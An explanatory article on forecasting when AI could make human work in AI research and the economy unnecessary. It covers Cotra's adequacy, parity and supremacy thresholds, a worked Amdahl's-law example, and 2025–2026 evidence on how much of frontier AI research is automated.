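# The obsolescence regime: when humans would no longer be needed for AI research and the economy, and how to forecast it

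## What the obsolescence regime is and how its onset can be defined

The obsolescence regime is a possible future state in which AI systems can do the work that people now do in research and the economy, so that nobody needs human contributions to compete. A company that relied on people for its research would fall behind one that relied on AI. People might still work, as they still play chess, but output would no longer depend on it. The idea is part of a debate, now about sixty years old, about what happens once machines can design better machines. To forecast when this state would begin, forecasters must first define what would count as its beginning, which is a good part of the difficulty.

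The name comes from *Planned Obsolescence*, a blog about the future of AI and about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), which the journalist Kelsey Piper and Ajeya Cotra launched in 2023. Cotra has worked on AI research and strategy since 2018, for years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and more recently at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. In the blog's first post, *What we're doing here*, Cotra describes an attempt to think ahead to a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. The definition above is based on her later post *AIs accelerating AI research*, from April 2023. She doesn't formally define the regime there, but places it at the end of a process in which AI takes over more and more of AI research, meaning all the work of designing, training, testing and improving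 AI systems, including engineering. She thinks the full obsolescence regime will probably follow soon after AI systems have entirely automated that research.

### Good's argument and Cotra's objection

Cotra starts from a 1965 passage by the early computer scientist I. J. Good. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

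A machine that can improve its own design will produce the explosion Good describes only if it gets better at finding improvements at least as fast as they become harder to find. Good did not argue that this condition holds, and only data on research can settle whether it does. Cotra objects instead that Good starts with a machine that already beats everyone at everything and leaves out the years before it exists.

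That omission, Cotra writes, suggests a history in two phases. At first humans do all the AI research, and progress is steady enough to extrapolate. Then they succeed in building a superintelligence, which does all the research from then on. Without slow human researchers holding the work back, perhaps years of progress fit into days or weeks. Cotra finds this too all-or-nothing. GPT-4, the leading model when she was writing, could not take over AI research, but it could write code, suggest experiments and help find bugs. Her evidence that this already mattered was thin and, as she acknowledged, anecdotal. Several machine-learning researchers she knew had begun handing simple tasks to language models, and one of them put off all coding for six hours when ChatGPT went down.

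She therefore describes a loop that begins when researchers delegate a little of their work to current models, which makes the next generation somewhat easier to build. The new models can handle harder and more varied tasks, so researchers delegate more, and the generation after that comes sooner still. If nothing fundamental blocks the loop, AI systems end up doing all the work of designing more powerful AI systems, at an inhuman pace.

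Cotra and Good describe much the same outcome but different paths to it, and the path affects how the onset can be dated. For Good, the onset is the completion of a particular machine. Cotra describes a gradual change, so someone has to choose which point in it counts as the onset. Even if AI reaches that point gradually, progress afterward could be very fast. Cotra and Piper argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its human employees would be able to multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and that this workforce could produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year if it worked on AI research.

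### Three claims in one word

Calling human workers obsolete can mean that production would not fall if they stopped working, that people who work without AI lose out to competitors who use it, or that people no longer make the decisions that matter, even if they still do other work. Writers switch between these meanings, so a forecast of one can easily be mistaken for a forecast of another.

Farming shows how far apart they can lie. In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that if farmers had to give up their machines and work like medieval peasants, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. A farmer without machinery has had no chance against a farmer with it for a long time. Yet if nobody did any farm work, the tractors and combine harvesters would stand in the fields and everyone would starve. So the claim about competition has been true of agriculture for generations,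 with the claim about output false throughout, and few people would describe that as the obsolescence of farmers. (Farm labourers, who left the land in great numbers, might have put it differently.)

In chess all three claims hold. A person teamed with a chess program can still draw against another program, as Cotra points out, but only by deferring to the program on every move, so the person adds nothing. Elsewhere, authority could pass to machines before they can do all the work, or well after. A board of directors might follow a model's advice on every large question while the company still needed thousands of human staff to carry out the decisions. A legislature might reserve certain decisions for people long after machines had become better at making them. In either case, competition is the most likely thing to push decisions from people to machines.

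The definition of onset should rest on the claim about output, because only that claim involves a quantity one could in principle measure. The claim about output also implies part of the claim about competition, because once machines alone would produce more than people alone, anyone who insists on using only people will be outcompeted.

### Removing the humans

Cotra wants a precise test because, she writes, a change in the definition of "powerful AI" can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects it within a few years. Her test asks how much productivity in a given sector of the economy would fall if all the humans were gone from it. So far, the answer has been 100% in every major sector. It is still 100% in agriculture, even though modern farms have far more machinery than farms had in the year 1000.

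She marks three points on the way down from 100%. *Adequacy* is the first point at which machines alone can produce any output in the sector. Removing the humans would still be catastrophic for production, but some output would continue. Machines have never yet been able to do this.

*Parity* is the first point at which removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the humans. Both losses are measured against the combined output of humans and AIs, so parity is also the first point at which the AIs alone would outproduce the humans alone. People would probably still be better than AI at many important subtasks then, and losing them would still slow the sector.

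At *supremacy*, removing the humans would raise the sector's productivity, because the time spent dealing with them and the cost of feeding them exceed what they add. Chess is at this stage if the aim is to win as many games as possible per dollar.

The loss from removing AI and the loss from removing humans need not add up to 100% of a sector's output. If removing AI would cut output by 70%, removing humans could still cut it by far more than 30%, because humans and machines are complements: each makes the other more productive. Farming, for example, would lose more than 90% of its yield without machinery and all of it without farmers, so the two losses total more than 190%. The total can also be close to zero. If two teams could each do a whole job alone, removing either one would barely reduce output. A report that AI now contributes enormously to a company's output is therefore weak evidence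 about how the company would fare without people.

Adequacy may well pass without anyone noticing. Nobody will test for it, since a company gains nothing by handing its research to systems that are barely capable of doing it. When she wrote her 2026 post, Cotra thought that AI research had not reached adequacy. If giant teams of AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) replaced all the humans in AI research and engineering, she expected the agents to get catastrophically stuck and progress to stop within weeks. But she was not certain, because agents could already run for a long time, start other agents, instruct them and leave them notes. Perhaps tens of thousands of them, despite writing a lot of bad code, would advance the frontier a little over some years.

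The later thresholds have much the same problem. The test depends on a situation that does not occur, since no leading AI company will dismiss its researchers to see what happens. Observers can instead track how researchers divide their hours between doing the work and directing agents, or how a research budget is split between machines and salaries. There are also small natural experiments, such as an outage that removes the AI for an afternoon or a public holiday that removes most of the humans for a day, but these are too short to be very informative. Agents may work well through a long weekend on a queue of experiments that somebody set up on Friday, yet be unable to make progress a month later. Any use of the test therefore needs to state how long the absence lasts, and it probably has to last at least weeks to be informative.

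### Six milestones, and a threshold of 25%

The test works for any sector, but Cotra expects progress in AI research and AI production to determine how quickly all the others follow. AI production covers the mines, chip factories, chip-equipment makers, data centres and power plants needed to make and run AI. Applying the three thresholds to both sectors gives six milestones.

She expects the six milestones to come in sequence, with AI research first, because she thinks progress there would lead to the rest. At parity in AI research, the field would in effect have millions of researchers, where it now has thousands. Progress would speed up massively and bring AI research to supremacy. The resulting systems would need orders of magnitude less data than today's to learn new skills, including controlling robots, mining, electrical engineering and semiconductor manufacturing. Reaching adequacy,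 parity and supremacy in AI production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machinery for it to operate. Each step in this argument is open to dispute, especially the one from fast research to fast industry.

Cotra thinks the last of the six, supremacy in AI production, would bring supremacy in practically any physical contest with an objective result, because AI production draws on so many physical and scientific skills. She counts a result as objective if an alien, once told the goal, could judge whether it had been achieved, as with an object reaching space or a mine yielding ore. People would be worse than useless in bringing about any such result. That level of supremacy lies well beyond self-sufficient AI, her term for AI systems that could physically maintain and multiply themselves if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*,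 Cotra and Lee disagree almost completely about that prospect.

Before she had these terms, Cotra used a single numerical threshold. In her predictions for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, she counted AI research as fully or almost fully automated if the leading AI company on a given date could fire all its members of technical staff and its rate of progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She called the figure pretty arbitrary and invited readers to make it stricter or looser. At the time, she thought, firing the staff would have stopped progress almost entirely. In her description of a company past the threshold, human researchers would set broad goals worth several years of work by several people, such as "develop more sample-efficient optimization algorithms", and teams of thousands of agents would pursue them by running dozens of experiments on hundreds of processors.

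So "full automation" in this sense still allows human researchers to help, and they may account for up to a quarter of the pace of research. Cotra later placed the threshold somewhat beyond parity in AI research, but short of supremacy.

The threshold is also narrower in scope than the newer test. It covers the removal of only one company's technical staff, so the leading company's agents could still read what researchers at rival companies and universities publish. The newer test covers the whole sector, so those researchers would be gone too. A company might therefore pass the 25% threshold some time before AI research as a sector could go without humans with as little loss.

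The obsolescence regime covers both research and the economy, so it begins later than any milestone for AI research alone. Parity in AI research could arrive while people still built every power plant and ran every chip factory, and their contribution would then be plainly necessary. Supremacy in AI production would put the economy inside the regime on nearly any definition. The onset falls somewhere between these two milestones, so a forecast of when AI research will be automated gives the date of an earlier event, which may or may not lead quickly to the regime.

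### A worked example

The arithmetic behind the thresholds is easiest to see in an invented case. The numbers in this illustration come from no laboratory.

Suppose that one unit of research needs ten tasks, done one after the other, and that each takes a human one hour. AI does eight of them 20 times faster than a human. It does the other two at 1/50 of human speed, for example because it needs fifty attempts to get each one right. When humans and AI work together, each task goes to whichever is faster. The AI finishes its eight tasks in 8/20 = 0.4 hours and the humans do their two in 2 hours, so the unit takes 2.4 hours.

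Without the AI, the humans need 10 hours per unit, so output per hour falls by 76%, to 2.4/10 = 24% of what it was. Without the humans, the AI needs 0.4 hours for the eight tasks it is good at and 2 × 50 = 100 hours for the other two. That makes 100.4 hours per unit, a 98% loss of output per hour.

A laboratory in this position would need AI to compete, because with it the laboratory would work more than four times as fast as a rival without it, and the rival would lose. But its work would almost stop if its people left. As in farming, the claim about competition is true and the claim about output is false. The AI has already reached adequacy, since it could finish the work alone in 100.4 hours. If it had been unable to do just one of the ten tasks, removing the humans would have reduced output by 100%, however good it was at the other nine.

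Now let the AI improve on its two weak tasks and on nothing else.

| AI's speed on the two weak tasks | Hours with humans and AI | Hours without AI | Hours without humans | Output lost without humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 of human speed | 2.4 | 10 | 100.4 | 98% |
| 1/2 of human speed | 2.4 | 10 | 4.4 | 45% |
| 4/5 of human speed | 2.4 | 10 | 2.9 | 17% |

When the AI works at half of human speed on its two weak tasks, removing the humans cuts output by 45% and removing the AI still cuts it by 76%, so the laboratory has passed parity. At four fifths of human speed, removing the humans cuts output by 17%, which is within Cotra's 25% threshold. The actual pace of research stays at 2.4 hours per unit in every row, because humans are still faster at those two tasks and keep doing them. Tracking only the laboratory's output would therefore not reveal its shift from near-total dependence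 on its staff to near independence.

If *s* is the AI's speed on the weak tasks as a fraction of human speed, the AI alone needs 0.4 + 2/*s* hours. It reaches parity when that time falls below 10 hours, at *s* of about 0.21, and the 25% threshold when that time falls below 2.4/0.75 = 3.2 hours, at *s* of about 0.71. If the AI's speed on the weak tasks doubled every six months, it would reach parity after about 20 months and the 25% threshold after about 31.

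These dates depend mainly on the weakest tasks, and improvement on the eight strong tasks hardly changes them. If the AI did the strong tasks instantly, parity would come less than a month earlier. The 25% threshold would come slightly later, at *s* = 0.75, because the two tasks that people do would then take up all the time, so losing those people would slow the work proportionally more.

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. In the discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one contributor applies this to AI research: if the activities in which AI gives little help make up at least 1% of the workload, progress can accelerate at most 100-fold. The same contributor suggests reading the milestones in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, as describing the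 weakest capability, which holds back the rest. A "superhuman coder", for example, has to outperform all research engineers at all pure engineering tasks, including the ones hardest for AI.

The contributor also concedes that this is too simple, and so is the illustration. Strength in one task can sometimes make up for weakness in another. A system with superb judgement about which experiments to run needs fewer of them, so it matters less that each runs slowly. A task that takes one agent fifty hours may take a hundred agents much less if they can divide it, or just as long if they cannot, so "speed" in the example has to include whatever extra copies contribute. The example also leaves out the time it takes to work with people. Suppose that passing work to humans and back adds half an hour to every unit. Working together then takes 2.9 hours, the same as the AI would need alone if it did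 its two weak tasks at four fifths of human speed. Any further gain on those tasks would bring supremacy while the AI was still worse than people at both.

### What AI can do and what people let it do

The removal test is ambiguous about whether the machines are allowed to reorganise when the humans leave, though the example obscures this. This matters because a model may have every skill a job demands but no access to the building, the accounts or the tools.

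The ambiguity matters little for AI research, because the work happens on computers, a new agent is a copy of an old one, and Cotra's version of the thought experiment lets giant teams of agents take over the vacant posts. It makes a large difference for AI production. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she describes AI systems that could sustain themselves if people had installed them throughout the supply chain for chips and power, but people haven't. If humans still built and maintained the power plants, for example, and all the humans died, the AI systems might struggle to build and deploy robots before the electricity failed.

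Cotra prefers a milestone that depends on deployment because she expects deployment to follow soon after capability. She argues that once AI can handle every part of its own production, AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers will race to automate. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry is not a heavily regulated consumer business, and its culture favours new technology. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and they could buy or build the parts of the supply chain that lag.

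Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues the other side in a conversation with her published in Asterisk, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* He says AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so inside real organisations, doing real tasks. This limits how fast they can improve, because the data takes time to accumulate and people are reluctant to serve as test subjects while a system still makes mistakes. On this view, part of the capability comes from deployment, so developers cannot finish the capability before rolling it out.

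Both positions could be right, because they concern different cases. The conversation is mainly about products like travel booking, whose customers mind when something goes wrong. Cotra's short delay concerns firms that automate themselves, where the people who suffer from errors are also those best able to fix them. If both are right, AI research would be automated early and much of the economy a good deal later. Narayanan is known for treating AI as a normal technology that spreads at the speed of earlier ones. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of his keynote at a machine-learning conference, defends this framework as correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, "such as through recursive self-improvement". Their main disagreement is over whether automated research would be such a discontinuity.

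Test scores do not settle how much of the gap is due to slow deployment. One example from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, is GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from a wide range of occupations in the US economy. It involved hundreds of experts and probably cost millions of dollars to make. Soon after the benchmark was released, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, and Claude Opus 4.6 likely did better still, but the economic effects of AI stayed muted. Epoch AI attributes this at least partly to the benchmark, which does not fully reflect the work, and not just to slow adoption. This is what one would expect if jobs resemble the ten-task unit, because the tasks that fit neatly into a benchmark are likely to be the ones AI is good at, and a worker's value may lie mostly in the others.

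### Why "AGI" is a poor marker of the onset

Most public forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which sounds close to the obsolescence regime, but people have applied the term to much less capable systems. According to RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026), a consensus formed among technology commentators on X in the last days of 2025 that AGI had arrived, after updates to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, let it finish complex programming jobs more reliably and with less supervision. Cotra disagreed, noting that the model behind the tool could not yet run a vending machine at a profit, for example. But she did not think the dispute worth much effort, and she tries to avoid the term because it "practically begs to be watered down".

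Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel at the DealBook conference in New York where the moderator asked whether AGI, which he defined as AI that can do everything humans can do, was more likely than not by 2030. About seven of the ten panellists said yes. He later asked whether AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years, and eight of the ten said yes. These answers are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that AI able to do everything humans can do would probably be available for half of those ten years. When Cotra asked about the tension, the panellists backed away from the definition, questioning what AGI really meant and suggesting that we more or less had it already. She thinks this has a lasting effect. People who believe AGI is already here, but see little change, conclude that it doesn't matter much and stop asking when AI that can do everything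 humans can do might arrive.

Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an excerpt from a 2026 book about the AI industry, rejects the term on similar grounds and replaces it with "Obsoleting Machine", meaning a machine that produces labour. The excerpt compares today's models to consultants who can each be hired only once. Each one reads up on the project, does a limited amount of work and is replaced by a new one. An Obsoleting Machine would join the team indefinitely and do the job from end to end. The excerpt stresses that automating 99.9% of a process can be far from automating all of it, and notes that self-driving cars and automated customer service still need some human intervention.

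The ten-task example shows that the usual definitions of AGI can go wrong in both directions. In both the first row and the last, the AI outperforms humans at eight tasks in ten. That satisfies a definition that requires AI to outperform humans at "most" tasks, but in the first row the laboratory would lose 98% of its output without its people. In the last row, the AI would fail the stricter definition that Cotra quotes from Wikipedia, which requires AI to match or surpass people "across virtually all cognitive tasks", because it is still slower than a human at two tasks. Yet the laboratory could dismiss everyone and lose only 17% of its output.

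## Which parts of AI research AI already does, and which still need people

How well a laboratory would do without its researchers depends mostly on the tasks that AI does worst, so judging how close AI research is to parity requires a list of the tasks involved. Economists who study automation usually take such lists from a database of about 1,000 US jobs, but it is too coarse for this purpose. For the occupation closest to AI researcher, the first task listed is to analyse problems and "develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

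Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt at a finer list. It divides the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. One category covers monitoring training runs and rescuing them when they go wrong, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping the models that the public uses running reliably. Epoch AI's researchers split a task when AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times, and they rated every task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

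| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Helps now and then, for example by looking something up or polishing a text | Work as they did before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
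| 5 | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

The researchers call their ratings quite subjective. They also warn that the list describes how people do AI research, and that future AI systems might make progress in other ways. For example, a team of agents might not need the memos that human teams write to summarise their results.

The step from 4 to 5 matters most for the removal test. A task rated 4 still involves a person, and we can't tell from the rating what would happen without them. Their approval might be a formality, or it might be when they notice that the whole experiment relies on a corrupted dataset.

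### From choosing a question to reading the result

According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), research scientists and research engineers drive most of the research at frontier companies. The report covers an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. In practice the two jobs overlap a good deal. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed to help most with engineering, especially coding.

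Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the most detailed account of the steps since then. Anthropic makes the Claude models and benefits if they look capable, so its figures need some care. But it is one of the few organisations that can observe frontier research from the inside.

People still choose most of the research questions at Anthropic, which reports that large gaps persist when Claude has to exercise judgement in choosing goals. AI does better at choosing between ideas it has been given, which is much easier than coming up with them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. In some cases their predictions were better than those of human experts.

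AI can sometimes design the experiments when people supply the question. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using roughly $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

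AI has most visibly taken over writing code. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Many staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Claude also reviews proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's public website.

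The evidence is more mixed for running and debugging. Anthropic reports that when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag, reproduced the failure and confirmed a fix, work that Anthropic estimates would normally take two to three days. In the most open-ended coding sessions, Claude's success rate, as judged by another copy of Claude, was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how much AI helps with the largest training runs, which require rules of thumb and quick interventions.

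Then somebody has to read the results and decide what to do next. To test how well Claude models do this, Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real working sessions when a colleague had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed the models the work up to that moment and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the human's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. These results show improvement between models on a fixed set of hard decisions, but they don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test used only moments when the human was known to have chosen badly.

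People still set the priorities for a whole laboratory. AI's ability to do this would be hard to test, because the consequences of a bad research agenda take months to appear and nobody sees what a different agenda would have produced.

Judging by Anthropic's descriptions, much of its coding and debugging would rate about 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Designing experiments would rate around 3 or 4 if the question is given and success is easy to score, and choosing questions and priorities would rate well below that. These ratings are a rough reading of the company's account, while Epoch AI's own ratings are for individual tasks. Researchers expected roughly this order when Owen (2024) interviewed them for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. They considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and predicted that near-term automation would concentrate on code.

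### Why easily checked work goes first

The length of a task affects whether AI can do it, but AI can do some very long tasks and still fails at much shorter ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark of large software projects that gives models far more computing time than older tests did. In one run, an AI worked for 19 days without human intervention, which cost $2,600. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56% of the tasks.

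*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains how AIs can complete such large software engineering (SWE) tasks. An AI can write tests for its program, run them, fix what fails and run them again. It may get confused or make a poor decision, but the next round of tests will usually expose the mistake. If it can keep noticing and repairing its own errors, there is no obvious point at which it has to stop.

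Easy checking helps AI in two ways. During training, the developer can automatically reward the model for every correct answer, and so can train it on a great many problems. Later, when the model does real work, it can check its own answers. Redwood Research thinks the second benefit is very large. It sees a big drop in performance when the AI cannot easily check its work while doing it, even if a developer can score that kind of work in training. It sees a smaller further drop when the work is hard for anyone to check.

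Redwood Research estimated that in March 2026, AI had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that would take a skilled human somewhere between a month and several years, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. That is around 20 times as long as the tasks AI completes at the same rate in METR's test set. For tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, the length seems to be a half to a third of METR's. Together, these estimates imply that AI can handle tasks 40 to 60 times longer when they are easy to check and need few new ideas than when they are typical of work at AI companies. At 90% reliability, the lengths are much shorter.

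Most research at AI companies either needs expensive experiments to check or takes judgement to devise, set up and interpret. Redwood Research's examples of the few exceptions are writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification, building simple internal tools, and trying out different instructions for a model where a good, cheap benchmark exists.

Some work is hard to classify as automated or not. At the CSET workshop, an employee of a frontier company said he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments (simulated tasks on which future models practise), far more than he could have built himself. But Redwood Research points out that it isn't easy to verify whether such an environment is any good, and that nobody is quite sure how much harm is done if a fair number are flawed. The number of environments may therefore overstate how much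 useful work the tools did.

Redwood Research also compared the two kinds of work. With one or two hours of written guidance, its system of agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects, though the code was of low quality. On a hard AI research task that was also easy to check but already heavily optimised, the agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, so even perfect checking doesn't get an AI very far once the obvious improvements are gone.

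The same distinction helps explain why two studies got different results. In Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models, agents easily beat human researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Anthropic's agents were trying to raise a score they could check at any time, whereas the other study relied on experts who knew the question to judge whether the answer was worth having. Two cases are weak evidence of how often agents would fail this way, but they are closer to ordinary research than an experiment with a score attached.

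### Amdahl's law and the slow tenth

If AI makes some tasks much faster and leaves others alone, the formula behind Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole. Let *p*₁ be the share of the original working time that the first task took and *s*₁ the number of times faster it now goes, and so on for the other tasks. Then

total speed-up = 1 / (*p*₁/*s*₁ + *p*₂/*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ/*s*ₙ)

Suppose that 90% of the work becomes *s* times faster and 10% stays at human speed. The work then takes 0.1 + 0.9/*s* of the time it took before, so the total speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.9/*s*). This is 5.3 when *s* = 10 and 9.2 when *s* = 100. The total speed-up can't exceed 1/0.1 = 10, because the 10% done at human speed would take as long as before even if the rest took no time.

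Near the ceiling, speeding up the fast tasks further adds little. Raising *s* from 100 to 1,000 increases the total speedup only from 9.2 to 9.9. Doubling the speed of the slow tenth, with *s* still at 100, increases it from 9.2 to 17.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. The company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The automated reviewer is an attempt to speed up review, after which another step will be the constraint.

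The dispute is over whether AI research fits the formula, which describes a process with a fixed list of tasks that needs the same amount of each one, however fast the others become. A laboratory that chose its experiments better might need fewer of the slow ones. If it needed half as many, they would take a twentieth of the original research time instead of a tenth, and the maximum speedup would rise from 10 times to 20.

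Redwood Research accepts this reply in principle. An AI that got more out of expensive experiments than people do would massively speed up AI research, and perhaps fully automate it. But to use experiments more efficiently than the best human experts, an AI would need research taste at least as good as theirs, which Redwood Research thought was at least several years away at the pace it saw in early 2026. AI's research taste was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. The reply therefore has little force until AI acquires this taste, which is the ability it most clearly lacks.

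There are less demanding ways around the slow steps. As Redwood Research understands it, much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, where very fast engineers with mediocre taste would already help a lot. People would still have to supply the ideas. Laboratories could also shift towards whichever kinds of work had become cheap. Redwood Research imagines AI that does easily checked software tasks a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people but is otherwise no better than today's. It expects that AI research would then speed up enormously by some route that hardly matters now, such as running vast numbers of very small experiments. The case is deliberately extreme, but it shows that the shares in the formula would change if prices changed enough.

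Anthropic similarly argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, come years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly enlarge something, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is good at that work. Even if it never acquires research taste, Anthropic argues, people could spend most of their time setting directions, which is only a few percent of the work, and leave the rest to Claude. The speed-up could still be dramatic. If setting directions were 5% of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of 20.

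The few percent could grow. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which automating one activity repeatedly reveals the need for some new human contribution. Research might then go very fast with people still at the centre of it. The report also describes three other pictures that participants had in mind. In one, hard tasks such as devising whole research programmes stay with people and limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law suggests. In another, AI that is already speeding up research soon overcomes each hard task, and the speedup grows from 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. In the last, automation also continues, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the acceleration. Whether that happens depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

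### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index behind this figure uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. "Leads" is level 4, at which Claude can do most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

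By subtraction, more than 64% of Anthropic's research work was at level 3, where AI does a lot of the labour but people direct it closely and make the decisions. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is still very steep, and if it continued, these proportions would be different within a year.

The reliability of the steep trend depends on how Anthropic made the ratings. It had its own models rate the work using internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A model might overrate its own contribution, or judge a task from chat messages that may omit the hours someone spent correcting the output. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, but the trend would also be distorted if staff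 had begun to describe their work differently once agents became common.

*Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, reports a milestone instead of a percentage. It says that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the company now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported the same month that over half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. A system that needs this much help may still be very useful, which is presumably why OpenAI called it an intern. These tasks look quite different under the removal test, because many of them would presumably have failed without the intervention.

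Outside tests support the same conclusion. In a November 2026 report, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its AI capabilities index at the time. None met its standard for an employee. Epoch AI's work differs from a frontier laboratory's, and it has less reason than Anthropic to adapt its routines to agents. But its work is still research, and the people who judged the output knew what they needed from it.

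### Share of code, share of tasks and speed of research

The share of code that AI writes, the share of tasks it carries out and the speed-up of research can change almost independently of one another. Anthropic's "80% of code" figure therefore doesn't imply that research is 80% of the way to automation, or that it must now go five times as fast.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. But even if coding had become eight times faster, it is only part of a research project. If it used to take 30% of the project's time (an invented share), then by Amdahl's law the project would go 1/(0.7 + 0.3/8) = 1.36 times as fast, a gain of about a third, even if AI wrote every line.

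The share of tasks that AI does is closer to what matters, but it depends on how tasks are weighted. Someone has to decide whether an hour spent choosing next year's main experiment counts as much as an hour spent renaming files. AI's share also grows when it does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but they did not bring the next model four years closer, because no one at Anthropic was going to spend four years on them.

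In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would with no AI, counting only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. People seem to be poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without help, and Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI tools slowed developers down.

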